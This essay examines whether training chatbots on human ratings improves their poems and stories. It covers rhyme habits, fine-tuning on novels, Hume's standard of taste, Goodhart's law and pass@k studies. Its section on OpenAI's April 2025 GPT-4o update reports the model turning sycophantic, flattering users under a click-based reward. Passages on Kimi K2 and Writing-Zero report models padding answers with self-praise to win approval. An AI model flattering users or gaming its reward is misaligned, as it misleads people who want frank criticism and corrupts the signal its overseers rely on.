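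The gains also varied by author. For 28 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt over the human ones more than half the time. But that count pools 21 general readers with three experts for each pair, so it mostly reflects the general readers' preferences. For 24 authors, readers chose the AI's excerpt more often with fine-tuning than with prompting. Training a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author.

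### Was it the ratings that held the model back?

GPT-4o lost 88% of its comparisons with trained writers when it was only prompted, but won most after a small amount of further training. OpenAI's own training, which included human preferences, therefore hadn't taught the model to write as well as it could learn to.

The study doesn't show that GPT-4o can write well in a voice of its own. An established author supplied the voice, and the summary supplied much of the invention. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh's passage, for example, describes a narrator who keeps rewatching footage of the September 11 attacks and admires a woman leaping from a tower. According to *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, such summaries are often half to three-quarters as long as the passage itself. Finding the words still took considerable skill, but the model didn't have to think of the scene or sustain it beyond 450 words.

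The fine-tuned model was also compared with writers who were imitating other authors for $75 an excerpt, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that these writers may not be especially good mimics. Beating their imitations doesn't show that the model could beat stories they wrote in their own voices. The model's excerpts weren't compared with the original authors' work, because readers might have recognised the passages or found them online. GPT-4o also corrected the model's grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies before anyone judged its excerpts. The writers could take as long as they liked.

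The study also did not compare books with ratings. To do that, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on an author's books and another copy of the same model on experts' ratings of its imitations of that author. They would also need a copy trained on ordinary human prose, which might remove the clichés just as well. Without that copy, researchers can't tell whether the books had to be good. The study did compare fine-tuning with prompting, but fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompts.

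Expert preferences can mislead too. After learning which excerpts AI had written, one writer said they had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Someone rating training data could make the same mistake.

Training on whole books avoids some of these limits. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) summarised public-domain novels at several levels, from the premise down to individual scenes. They then trained a model to go from a prompt to a plan and a full book. The model outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in their evaluation of writing quality. Zierstek and colleagues argue that fiction needs deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, which developers train assistants to avoid. If they are right, part of the problem is asking one model to be both an honest assistant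 and a novelist, and more ratings of the usual kind wouldn't solve it.

### Choices, corrections and pages

An edit carries much more information than the single bit in a choice between two poems, because it marks a place in the text and supplies new words. Picking one starting point in a 205-word paragraph can alone carry nearly eight bits. A page from a novel carries even more, because fine-tuning adjusts the model's prediction of every token. If the model typically gives each token a probability of one in eight, a 400-token page holds about 1,200 bits that the model couldn't predict. Seven such pages would contain more information than all 7,429 of Gwern Branwen's choices between tunes, although much of it would concern names and events rather than how to write.

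Edits and books also contain sentences that the model might almost never write. If all the model's goldfish poems end "with love and grace", a writer's edit or a book of poems can supply a better last line, which a score cannot do.

But whether examples help depends on which ones are used. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, fine-tuning on examples made the stories more predictable before DPO began. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, by contrast, fine-tuned on examples from novelists, and a detector no longer classified the results as machine-made.

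Books also have a limitation, because they don't contain the model's mistakes. They don't show a model that it has named too many characters Elias, or that it should cut its third epilogue. Someone has to read the model's writing to notice these mistakes, and then either give the writing a lower rating or edit them out.

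## How has the writing of widely used chatbots changed since they began to be trained on ratings?

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a reporter asked the poet Walt Hunter what had inspired one of his poems and gave ChatGPT his answer as a prompt. According to Vice's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Bad at Poetry, According to Poets*, the chatbot's poem kept returning to the words "childhood" and "loss", and it rhymed although the reporter had asked it not to. Hunter rather liked one phrase, "like a forgotten moss", but objected to images that appear only because they rhyme with "loss".

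### Quatrains by default

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) measured these habits by comparing 5,760 poems that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 24 forms and styles with about 3,700 poems from two American poetry websites.

| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
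| Poems mainly in iambic metre (hand-checked sample) | just under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

The models wrote "we" unusually often, and 75% of GPT-4's poems contained "echo" or "whisper". When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a limerick about social commentary, it wrote five rhymed quatrains. GPT-4 used iambic metre less than GPT-3.5 did. Iambic metre alternates unstressed and stressed syllables, as most English verse did before the twentieth century. The researchers think GPT-4 used it less because it was better at following requests for forms without a regular metre, not because its default had changed.

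The prompts may have encouraged some of the rhyming. About three-quarters of the subjects were holidays or occasions such as weddings and graduations, and a person writing for Mother's Day might rhyme too. Heuser, in *Cultural Collapse* (2025), avoided this problem by using prompts as plain as "Write a poem". Nine models from five companies and one research institute rhymed 93% to 99% of the time when the prompt didn't mention rhyme. By the same measure, between 84% and 91% of English-language poems rhymed for about three centuries, but only 4% of those by postwar poets do. When Heuser asked for unrhymed poems, including blank verse and imitations of Walt Whitman, the models still rhymed 53% of the time on average. Google's Gemini Pro rhymed 88% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 rhymed 25% of the time.

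### Did the raters want rhyme?

Gwern Branwen, whose experiment with tunes failed to show an improvement, blames raters for chatbots' habit of rhyming. Anyone who speaks English can hear whether a poem rhymes, but unrhymed poems are harder to judge and less popular. Raters in a hurry would therefore tend to choose the rhymed poem, and training on their choices would teach the model to rhyme. Rettberg (2026) makes a similar argument in *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?* A base model learns what is typical of the texts people call poems, and training on ratings then teaches it what stressed, underpaid non-experts accept as a good poem. Rettberg couldn't immediately think of a good way to test this.

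The rhyme could also come from the text used to train the base model. Heuser found that poems in the training data rhymed no more often than poems missing from it, but this comparison covered only literary collections. Marianne Gunderson pointed out in Rettberg's reading group that the web also contains a lot of amateur verse, which may rhyme more.

Heuser's comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 is better evidence. Heuser gave both versions the first five lines of poems to continue. When the poems were by postwar poets, the base model rhymed about 10% of the time and the version trained as an assistant about 60%. Both versions had learned from the same amateur verse, so that verse alone can't explain the difference.

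A mild preference among raters would be enough to produce a change this large. An increase in the share of rhymed poems from 10% to 60% multiplies the odds of rhyme by 13.5. Under the exact solution for KL-penalised training, with β = 0.1, this requires a reward gap of 0.26, which corresponds to raters choosing the rhymed poem about 56% of the time. A general preference for familiar text explains the change less well. It should make a rare kind of poem rarer, unless individual rhymed poems are much more predictable than unrhymed ones.

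However, Meta fine-tuned the assistant version on examples as well as preferences. If those examples contained many rhymed poems, they could have produced some or all of the effect without any rater preferring rhyme.

Branwen's explanation also led to a prediction that Claude would not have the habit, because Anthropic had trained it partly on an AI model's judgements, guided by written principles that had nothing to do with rhyme. Some early users found Claude's poems more varied. But when Heuser tested three Claude models, they rhymed about as often as the other models when the prompt didn't specify whether to rhyme. This doesn't refute Branwen's explanation, because Anthropic used human ratings too.

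People have blamed RLHF too quickly before. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, originally had a title ending in "due to RLHF", but its author later learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model. Ratings had still played a part, because OpenAI's documentation listed the model as fine-tuned on human-written examples and on model answers that raters had given top marks. In a reply to another post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a user recalls that text-davinci-002 easily wrote unrhymed poems, while ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, kept writing rhymed ones. If that memory is accurate, the habit of rhyming began with RLHF or with something else OpenAI changed at the same time.

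### From jingles to weary free verse

In *AI Is Incapable of Poetry* (2026), the American poet and columnist Katha Pollitt describes asking ChatGPT twice, about a year apart, for a poem in her style. The first poem resembled a greeting-card jingle. The second was free verse about a long office meeting, with sirens outside and a woman counting her tips. Pollitt didn't consider the second poem better. She wrote that it had "all the tics of contemporary mediocre poetry", though dozens of magazines would probably publish it. It had also lost the first poem's cheerfulness, and she found an air of exhaustion and depression in the poems by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

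The new style may be as formulaic as the old one. In ChatGPT's poem, the meeting runs long "as meetings do", and the next stanza begins "Outside, the city". Claude's poem includes "Outside, the street does what streets do". The excerpts clearly resemble each other, though the models come from rival companies, but two excerpts can't establish a pattern.

Pollitt's test records one reader's response to one request, and it can't show whether the chatbot's default style changed or its imitation of particular poets improved. Pollitt insists that the second poem isn't how Pollitt writes, but found enough echoes in it to feel unsettled all day. A model that had become better at imitation would avoid jingling rhymes for this request even if it still rhymed when asked simply for a poem.

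The older style hasn't disappeared. In early 2026, a reader of Hollis Robbins's newsletter posted a chatbot's entry for a poetry contest. The poem has three rhymed quatrains, and its last line uses "whisper" twice. Branwen replied that the hums, ghosts, echoes and whispers were typical of chatbots, and that their poetry had been very bad for three years.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) measures the vocabulary of models' poems, but not how often they rhyme. Words such as "light" and "world" are very common in every model's poems, while others are typical of particular families, such as "plea" for Google's Gemma and "oh" for Mistral's Ministral. The researchers at first doubted that the models could rhyme, because the same few pairs kept recurring, but in a large enough sample even very small models rhymed thousands of different words. This counts against a further part of Branwen's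 theory, that chatbots keep to a small set of rhymes because those are the only ones they have memorised. To check Pollitt's impression of a move to free verse, someone would need to give Heuser's plain prompts to current models.

### What the companies report

In November 2024 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o's creative writing had "leveled up" and become "more natural, engaging, and tailored" (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT just improved its creative writing chops*, 2024). In March 2025 it announced "improved intuition and creativity" and fewer emojis (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the March creative gains as "fuzzy" improvements, based on early testers' impressions. Neither announcement explains what training produced the change.

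OpenAI reported in August 2024 that users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o. The company said it couldn't describe exactly how the new version's responses differed.

The notes for 2026 mostly concern conversational tone. In February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded", and in March it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant give fewer long or bullet-heavy answers. OpenAI says one of the March updates "directly reflects user feedback", but this could mean either that it trained the model on ratings or that staff read complaints and fixed the problem. None of these entries mentions poems or stories.

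The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave more detail in its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. The model first learns to judge answers from preference data, then compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended tasks against written rubrics. Some of the rules prohibit known ways of winning approval without improving the answer, such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the answer is good. *Writing-Zero* measured the second fault in stories padded with self-praise. Human preferences still influence K2, but through a judge that also applies rules its developers wrote.

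### Thumbs-up for flattery

OpenAI most directly linked a change in ChatGPT's style to ratings after it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It had promised subtle changes that would make the model more intuitive, but the model became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

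In a simplified example with invented numbers, raising only the weight given to clicks makes a model favor flattery over frankness. A user asks whether their poem is any good. A frank reply earns 1 from the main reward and 0 from the clicks, while a flattering reply earns 0 from the main reward and 2 from the clicks. If the clicks have a weight of 0.25, the frank reply scores half a point higher overall. If the weight rises to 0.75, the flattering reply scores half a point higher. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, training at β = 0.25 makes the frank reply 88% likely with the lower weight and 12% likely with the higher one.

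In OpenAI's checks before release, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it and the automated tests generally looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, then reversed it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, acknowledges that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

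Even here the cause is only partly established. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode also concerned conversation rather than fiction, although a model that praises every draft is of little use to a writer who wants criticism.

### Public votes on creative writing

LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets anyone enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale:

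chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 35-point lead wins 55% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. Separate scores for creative writing show which models' answers visitors prefer in that category. The category is broad, though. It makes up about 30% of LMArena's prompts, but Chakrabarty and colleagues inspected a filtered sample and found that many of the prompts didn't meet a strict definition of creative writing.

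A model's overall score may also match few individual voters' tastes. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 voters. The average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.04, compared with 0.43 under another scoring method, Elo. Since the voters were the same, the lower figure is probably due in good part to fitting rankings to too few votes per person. But even a correlation of 0.43 means that individual voters' rankings often differ considerably from the overall one.

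*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) used 450 comparisons between popular models to examine which qualities of writing win votes. Texts that a language model judged more novel were slightly more likely to win, though the result just missed statistical significance. Scores for pragmaticality (whether expressions suit their context) predicted the crowd's votes but not experts' choices.

Companies can court these votes in several ways. One is to test a model anonymously before release, as OpenAI did with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. According to TestingCatalog's *macOS ChatGPT app updated alongside new OpenAI 4o model for creative writing* (2024), that version did particularly well in creative writing, but ChatGPT used a different model. The votes therefore didn't directly measure what ChatGPT's users received. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was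 tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released.

A company that tests many versions and keeps the winner also benefits from luck. If ten equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points above average. Later votes will remove that advantage, but they won't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' tastes. LMArena has released some of its prompts and votes, so developers can train models directly to match those tastes. This may be difficult for creative writing, because no model in Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests predicted even 60% of the votes.

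### Separating ratings from everything else

A chatbot's style can change for reasons other than ratings. OpenAI credited GPT-4.5's creative insights to a larger first stage of training. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, without changing the model's weights. By the summer of 2026, ChatGPT was declining to imitate famous authors closely. According to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, Ars Technica tested this and suspects that OpenAI is worried about lawsuits, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Pollitt might now get a different poem just because ChatGPT declines such requests.

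Branwen finds that models since OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering, behave somewhat like base models when a user pushes them far enough from their defaults. Branwen also doubts that anyone can still make a base model like GPT-3, because so much text on the web now comes from chatbots. If the training data includes ChatGPT's rhymed quatrains, a new base model may rhyme more even before it learns from any ratings. Comparing it with the version trained on ratings would then understate how much ratings have contributed over the years.

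To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers would have to fine-tune one base model on one set of examples and make several copies. One copy would receive no further training. Another would train on lay raters' choices, and a third on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, to show what the extra training does when the choices carry no information. All the copies would then answer the same plain requests for poems thousands of times, with the same settings and no system prompt.

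Researchers could test the theory about rhyme by training a fourth copy on pairs balanced so that the rhymed poem wins exactly half of the contests between rhymed and unrhymed poems. If this copy rhymed much less than the one trained on the raters' actual choices, the raters' preference for rhyme would be a cause of the habit. Before training anything, researchers could count how often raters chose the rhymed poem in existing preference data. If raters chose it only half the time, Branwen and Rettberg would need another explanation for rhyming in any model trained on those data.

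## Does fitting raters' preferences count as learning to write well?

If chatbots rhyme because their raters liked rhyme, the chatbots have learned what those raters like. Whether they have also learned something about writing depends on what makes a poem good and on how a person's choice between two poems relates to the poems' quality.

### Good judges and their verdicts

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile the belief that beauty exists in the reader's mind, so nobody's feeling about a poem can be false, with the belief that some verdicts are absurd. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a translator few people now read, level with Milton would seem as confused as someone who thought a pond was as big as the ocean. Hume's solution was to defer to good judges, who have sound sense, notice small details, have practice with the art in question, have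 compared many works and set prejudice aside. He defined the standard of taste as their "joint verdict".

This suggests an argument for training on ratings:

1. A poem is good if judges of this kind agree in approving of it.
2. The raters are judges of this kind.
3. Training makes the model write what the raters approve of.
4. Training therefore makes the model write good poems.

Hume would probably have denied that raters are good judges of writing. He thought good judges were rare, and that an important work must be read more than once because a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading. Raters usually read a poem once and quickly, and lay raters' shared taste in poetry has little in common with experts' taste.

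Developers could look for better raters but would need a way to recognise them. Hume's opponents have accused him of circular reasoning because he seems to define good art by good judges and good judges by their approval of good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that works that have pleased readers for centuries can be identified as good art without appealing to experts. Critics can draw rules from those works, and people show their taste by noticing where a new work follows or breaks the rules when others don't. Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong.

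A developer could run a similar test with poems by spoiling one line in each of fifty poems that have lasted, then hiring the people who find the spoiled lines. This would select attentive readers, but it might also favour readers who object to anything unfamiliar. Hume accepted that good writing can break the rules, and held that a rule is wrong if the supposed fault it forbids pleases readers.

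Even excellent judges' approval may be only evidence of quality. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, points out that ideal critics could "determine" a work's value in two senses. Their approval could make the work valuable, as votes make someone the winner of an election, or it could detect the value, as a thermometer detects a fever. In the first case, a model that fits critics' verdicts perfectly writes well by definition, but in the second it also copies any errors they share. Windsor mentions that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and that critics rediscovered him only in the early twentieth. A painting program trained on critics' choices in 1800 would presumably have learned not to paint like him.

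A follower of Hume can answer that the critics of 1800 don't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes his standard as the consensus of qualified judges over time and from many cultures. But nobody can collect ratings from future readers. Even if quality consists in the long-run verdict, today's ratings are only an early estimate of it, so in training, ratings serve as evidence of quality on both accounts.

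Hume also accepted that two good judges will sometimes disagree without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A reward model that pools choices from readers of all three ages combines three legitimate tastes into one score. But if the judges rate two poems as equally good, the exact solution for KL-penalised training leaves the ratio between the poems' probabilities unchanged, so fitting good judges' ratings needn't by itself make a model's writing uniform.

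### Ratings as a sign that can fail

If a rating is only an estimate of quality, training on it may make the estimate worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

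Applied to writing, the argument's premise is that ratings and quality are correlated in the texts people normally read. Training rewards anything that raises ratings, including features that accompany good writing without making it good. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, which tends to accompany informative answers. As training continues, the model produces more of these features, and ratings are no longer correlated with quality.

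A small calculation shows how much depends on the amount of selection pressure. Suppose raters choose from a set of draft poems, and one draft in 1,000 contains a trick they can't resist, such as a flattering dedication. They pick the best draft with the trick if there is one, and otherwise the best draft in the set. The table gives the winner's average quality, in standard deviations above an ordinary draft, both when the trick does no harm and when it makes a poem two standard deviations worse.

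| Drafts to choose from | Harmless trick | Harmful trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

Raters who didn't fall for the trick would reach 3.85 with 10,000 drafts. When the trick is harmful, raters who do fall for it would do better to take the first draft than to choose from 10,000. With 100 drafts they still make an excellent choice, because the trick rarely appears.

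*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a more general result. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Which form applies depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough compared with large differences in quality, a very high score still usually means a good poem. If they are more common, the highest scores come mostly from errors.

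Training on ratings can improve writing at first even if Goodhart's law holds. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency*, will miss some of the best players but should still get a better team than one who drafts at random. Experiments on stories fit this. Training improved the writing of models built by Li and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, while longer training on Reddit votes raised the quality of stories and then lowered it. The law gives developers a reason to stop training at some point, but they need judges who weren't used in the training to tell them when.

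The law also has less force if Hume is right that quality consists in the considered verdict of good judges, and the raters are good judges. A poem that wins their considered verdict then can't be bad, though a reward model can still mispredict that verdict when a language model is trained to maximize its score.

### Could the model already write this way?

Another objection is that the poems improve without the model learning a new ability, because the base model could already write such poems and training only made them more frequent. Lambert calls the general idea the elicitation theory and compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis, then make the car much faster by improving the parts around it. In one example, developers changed only the later training of a small open model called OLMoE and raised its average score on popular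 benchmarks from 35 to 48. Lambert thinks the theory is likely to hold only for lighter training, not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind leading models.

In mathematics and programming, researchers have tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

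1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of yielding to 256 attempts. If training only brings out existing abilities, the trained model should win when each model gets one attempt, and the base model should catch up when both get hundreds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of models. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one set of problems, the base model solved the 25 hardest within its reach less than 5% of the time, but it produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

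Later results are more mixed. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. In a crossover, the trained model does better than the base model with few attempts but worse with many. Limits on answer length had distorted some comparisons because they cut off base models more often. In a cleaner test with 1,060 problems, two small models showed a crossover, but two larger ones showed no clear loss.

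Yang also found that the effect of training varied widely between problems. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. On average, training helped with hard problems, and the losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems where the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to each. In separate controlled runs, models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts, but those fine-tuned on examples stayed ahead through 4,096.

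*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) offers the most direct evidence for the elicitation theory. It had a base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever that differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training and kept more variety than the trained model had. The base model therefore wrote nearly all of the solution, although it wouldn't normally have chosen the few substituted tokens.

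Other experiments found gains that are harder to explain as elicitation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models a teacher's help on problems near the limit of their ability, and their scores rose both when they had one attempt at a problem and when they had 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple skills into solutions that the base model didn't produce. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles many of these results. In its controlled tests, reinforcement learning added ability only when the first stage of training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard.

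Poems and stories are very common on the web, so by this reasoning training on ratings should mostly bring out what the base model can already write, except in unusual forms. But results from mathematics probably make training on ratings look better than it is, because a correct answer in mathematics stays correct however hard one trains for it, while a high rating may be a mistake.

### Comparing the best poems

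No one appears to have run a pass@k test on poems, and no program could mark the poems. *KARL* (2026), which is about training models to find and use information, uses a variant called max@k that would suit writing better. It takes the best score among k attempts, so it needs grades rather than right answers. On *KARL*'s tasks, the trained model's best score from two attempts exceeded its base model's best from sixteen.

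The closest equivalent for poetry is a set of contests that West and Potts held to judge each model by its best work. For each of four subjects (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they took five four-line poems from a base model and five from each of two trained versions, then used paired comparisons to pick a winner from the fifteen. The base model won all four contests for originality, none for pleasantness and one for overall preference. If the models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests by luck about once in 81 times.

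The overall preference result is more relevant to the elicitation theory. The base model's poems had the worst typical rank, 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them won one of the four contests. We would expect this if the base model could write good poems but rarely did, although a single win is very little evidence. "Best" here means preferred by raters, and preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training that follows preference could therefore bring out pleasant poems while making the most original ones rarer.

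Finding a rare good poem also requires someone to recognise it. Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that if computers could quickly find any solution they could check, writing plays as good as Shakespeare's would seem to require only a program that recognised great art. Aaronson suggests training one on the preferences of hundreds of experts, but says that only experiment can show how well it would work.

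### Practice makes a rare ability reliable

The best answer to the elicitation argument is that people also learn by becoming reliable at things they could already do occasionally. A pianist who plays a passage cleanly once in fifty attempts, then practises until it is clean every time, has learned to play it, even though she could sometimes play it before. A model that writes a good poem once in a hundred drafts needs 69 drafts for an even chance of producing one. If training makes half its drafts good, it needs only one draft for the same chance, and any reader would notice the improvement.

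The argument also needs a limit on the number of drafts because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a limit of a thousand drafts, the argument may hold for goldfish poems but not for novels.

The comparison with practice has its own limits, because pianists don't usually lose one piece by practising another, but Yang's model stopped solving a problem it used to solve. A model that reliably writes pleasant poems but can hardly write strange ones any more has learned one skill and lost another. Fine-tuning on books improved GPT-4o's imitations so much that its earlier training evidently left some of its potential unused.

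### Greeting cards

In a hypothetical case, every rater loves greeting cards. Training goes perfectly, and the model writes warm birthday rhymes that the raters still enjoy years later.

Goodhart's law doesn't apply if the aim was to please these raters, because the ratings reflected what they liked throughout training. If the aim was good poetry in general, the ratings were a poor guide from the start, so stopping early wouldn't help. The elicitation theory doesn't help judge the result either. The base model had already seen plenty of greeting-card verse, and training probably just made it the default, but training could bring out good poetry in the same way.

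Of the three accounts, only Hume's gives grounds for criticising the raters. He thought that even the "most vulgar ballads" have some harmony or nature in them, and that only a reader used to better work would find them harsh. On this view, raters who know only greeting cards notice a real merit in them but overrate it. But Hume also held that critics should judge a work by its purpose. Raters who had compared thousands of cards might be good judges of cards, and a model trained on their ratings would then have learned to write good ones, though this wouldn't show that it could write a good elegy.

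A critic of Hume might call this snobbery and say that poetry only has to please readers. That position is consistent, but it implies that the model, writing exactly the same poems, would have been a worse poet if the company had hired different raters.

### Poems that bore their raters after a month

In the other case, the raters love the poems at first but are tired of them a month later. Hume described this too, writing that some "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon "palls upon the taste". The raters' later judgement contradicts their earlier one, so we can find a fault without appealing to experts. Even someone who thinks that only pleasing readers matters has to decide whether the first reading or the later one counts.

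The timing of the ratings can reverse what the model learns. Suppose 73% of raters choose a florid poem over a plain one on first reading, which makes the florid poem's reward one point higher. If the two poems start out equally likely, training at β = 0.25 makes the florid one 98% likely. If the same raters reverse their preference after a month, training on the later choices makes it only 2% likely.

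First impressions are then a sign of lasting pleasure, but training on them can make that sign unreliable. Developers could fix this by asking the raters again later, which is easier than settling what quality is. But waiting would slow down training, and companies that send new versions to raters every week wouldn't get the answers in time.

### Turning the arguments into experiments

If Hume is right, people's verdicts should converge as they become better judges. Researchers could recruit readers in several countries and select some with the spoiled-line test. The selected readers would read each poem twice, without the author's name, before choosing. The researchers would then train a separate model on each country's choices. Good judges in one country should prefer writing from models trained on good judges' choices elsewhere to writing from models trained on unselected raters' choices.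 If the selected readers agree with foreign judges no more than other readers do, the skill the test measures doesn't lead to a common standard.

If the Goodhart argument is right, new judges' approval of poems from successive stages of a long training run should rise and then level off or fall, while the reward keeps rising. In the greeting-card case, judges from outside the group should be unimpressed even by the early gains. The timing of the disagreement would therefore help show whether developers had optimized the reward too hard or chosen the wrong raters.

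To test the elicitation theory, researchers could have a base model and its trained version both write 256 poems on each of fifty subjects, with a few example poems in the base model's prompt so that it reliably writes poems. Judges would pick the best poem from each set in a knockout tournament, and other judges would compare the two models' winners on each subject. If training only brings out existing ability, the trained model's lead should disappear as the sets grow from one poem to 256. If training adds ability, the lead should last, most likely in forms that are rare on the web. Each tournament takes 255 comparisons, so the experiment would need 25,500 before the winners are compared, about as many as a large set of training ratings contains.

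Testing the month-later case would require two groups of readers. One group would reread the same poem after a month, while the other would read a new poem by the model every day. If the first group gets bored, the individual poems don't hold up to rereading. If only the second group does, each poem may be good, but readers are tired of the poems being so alike.
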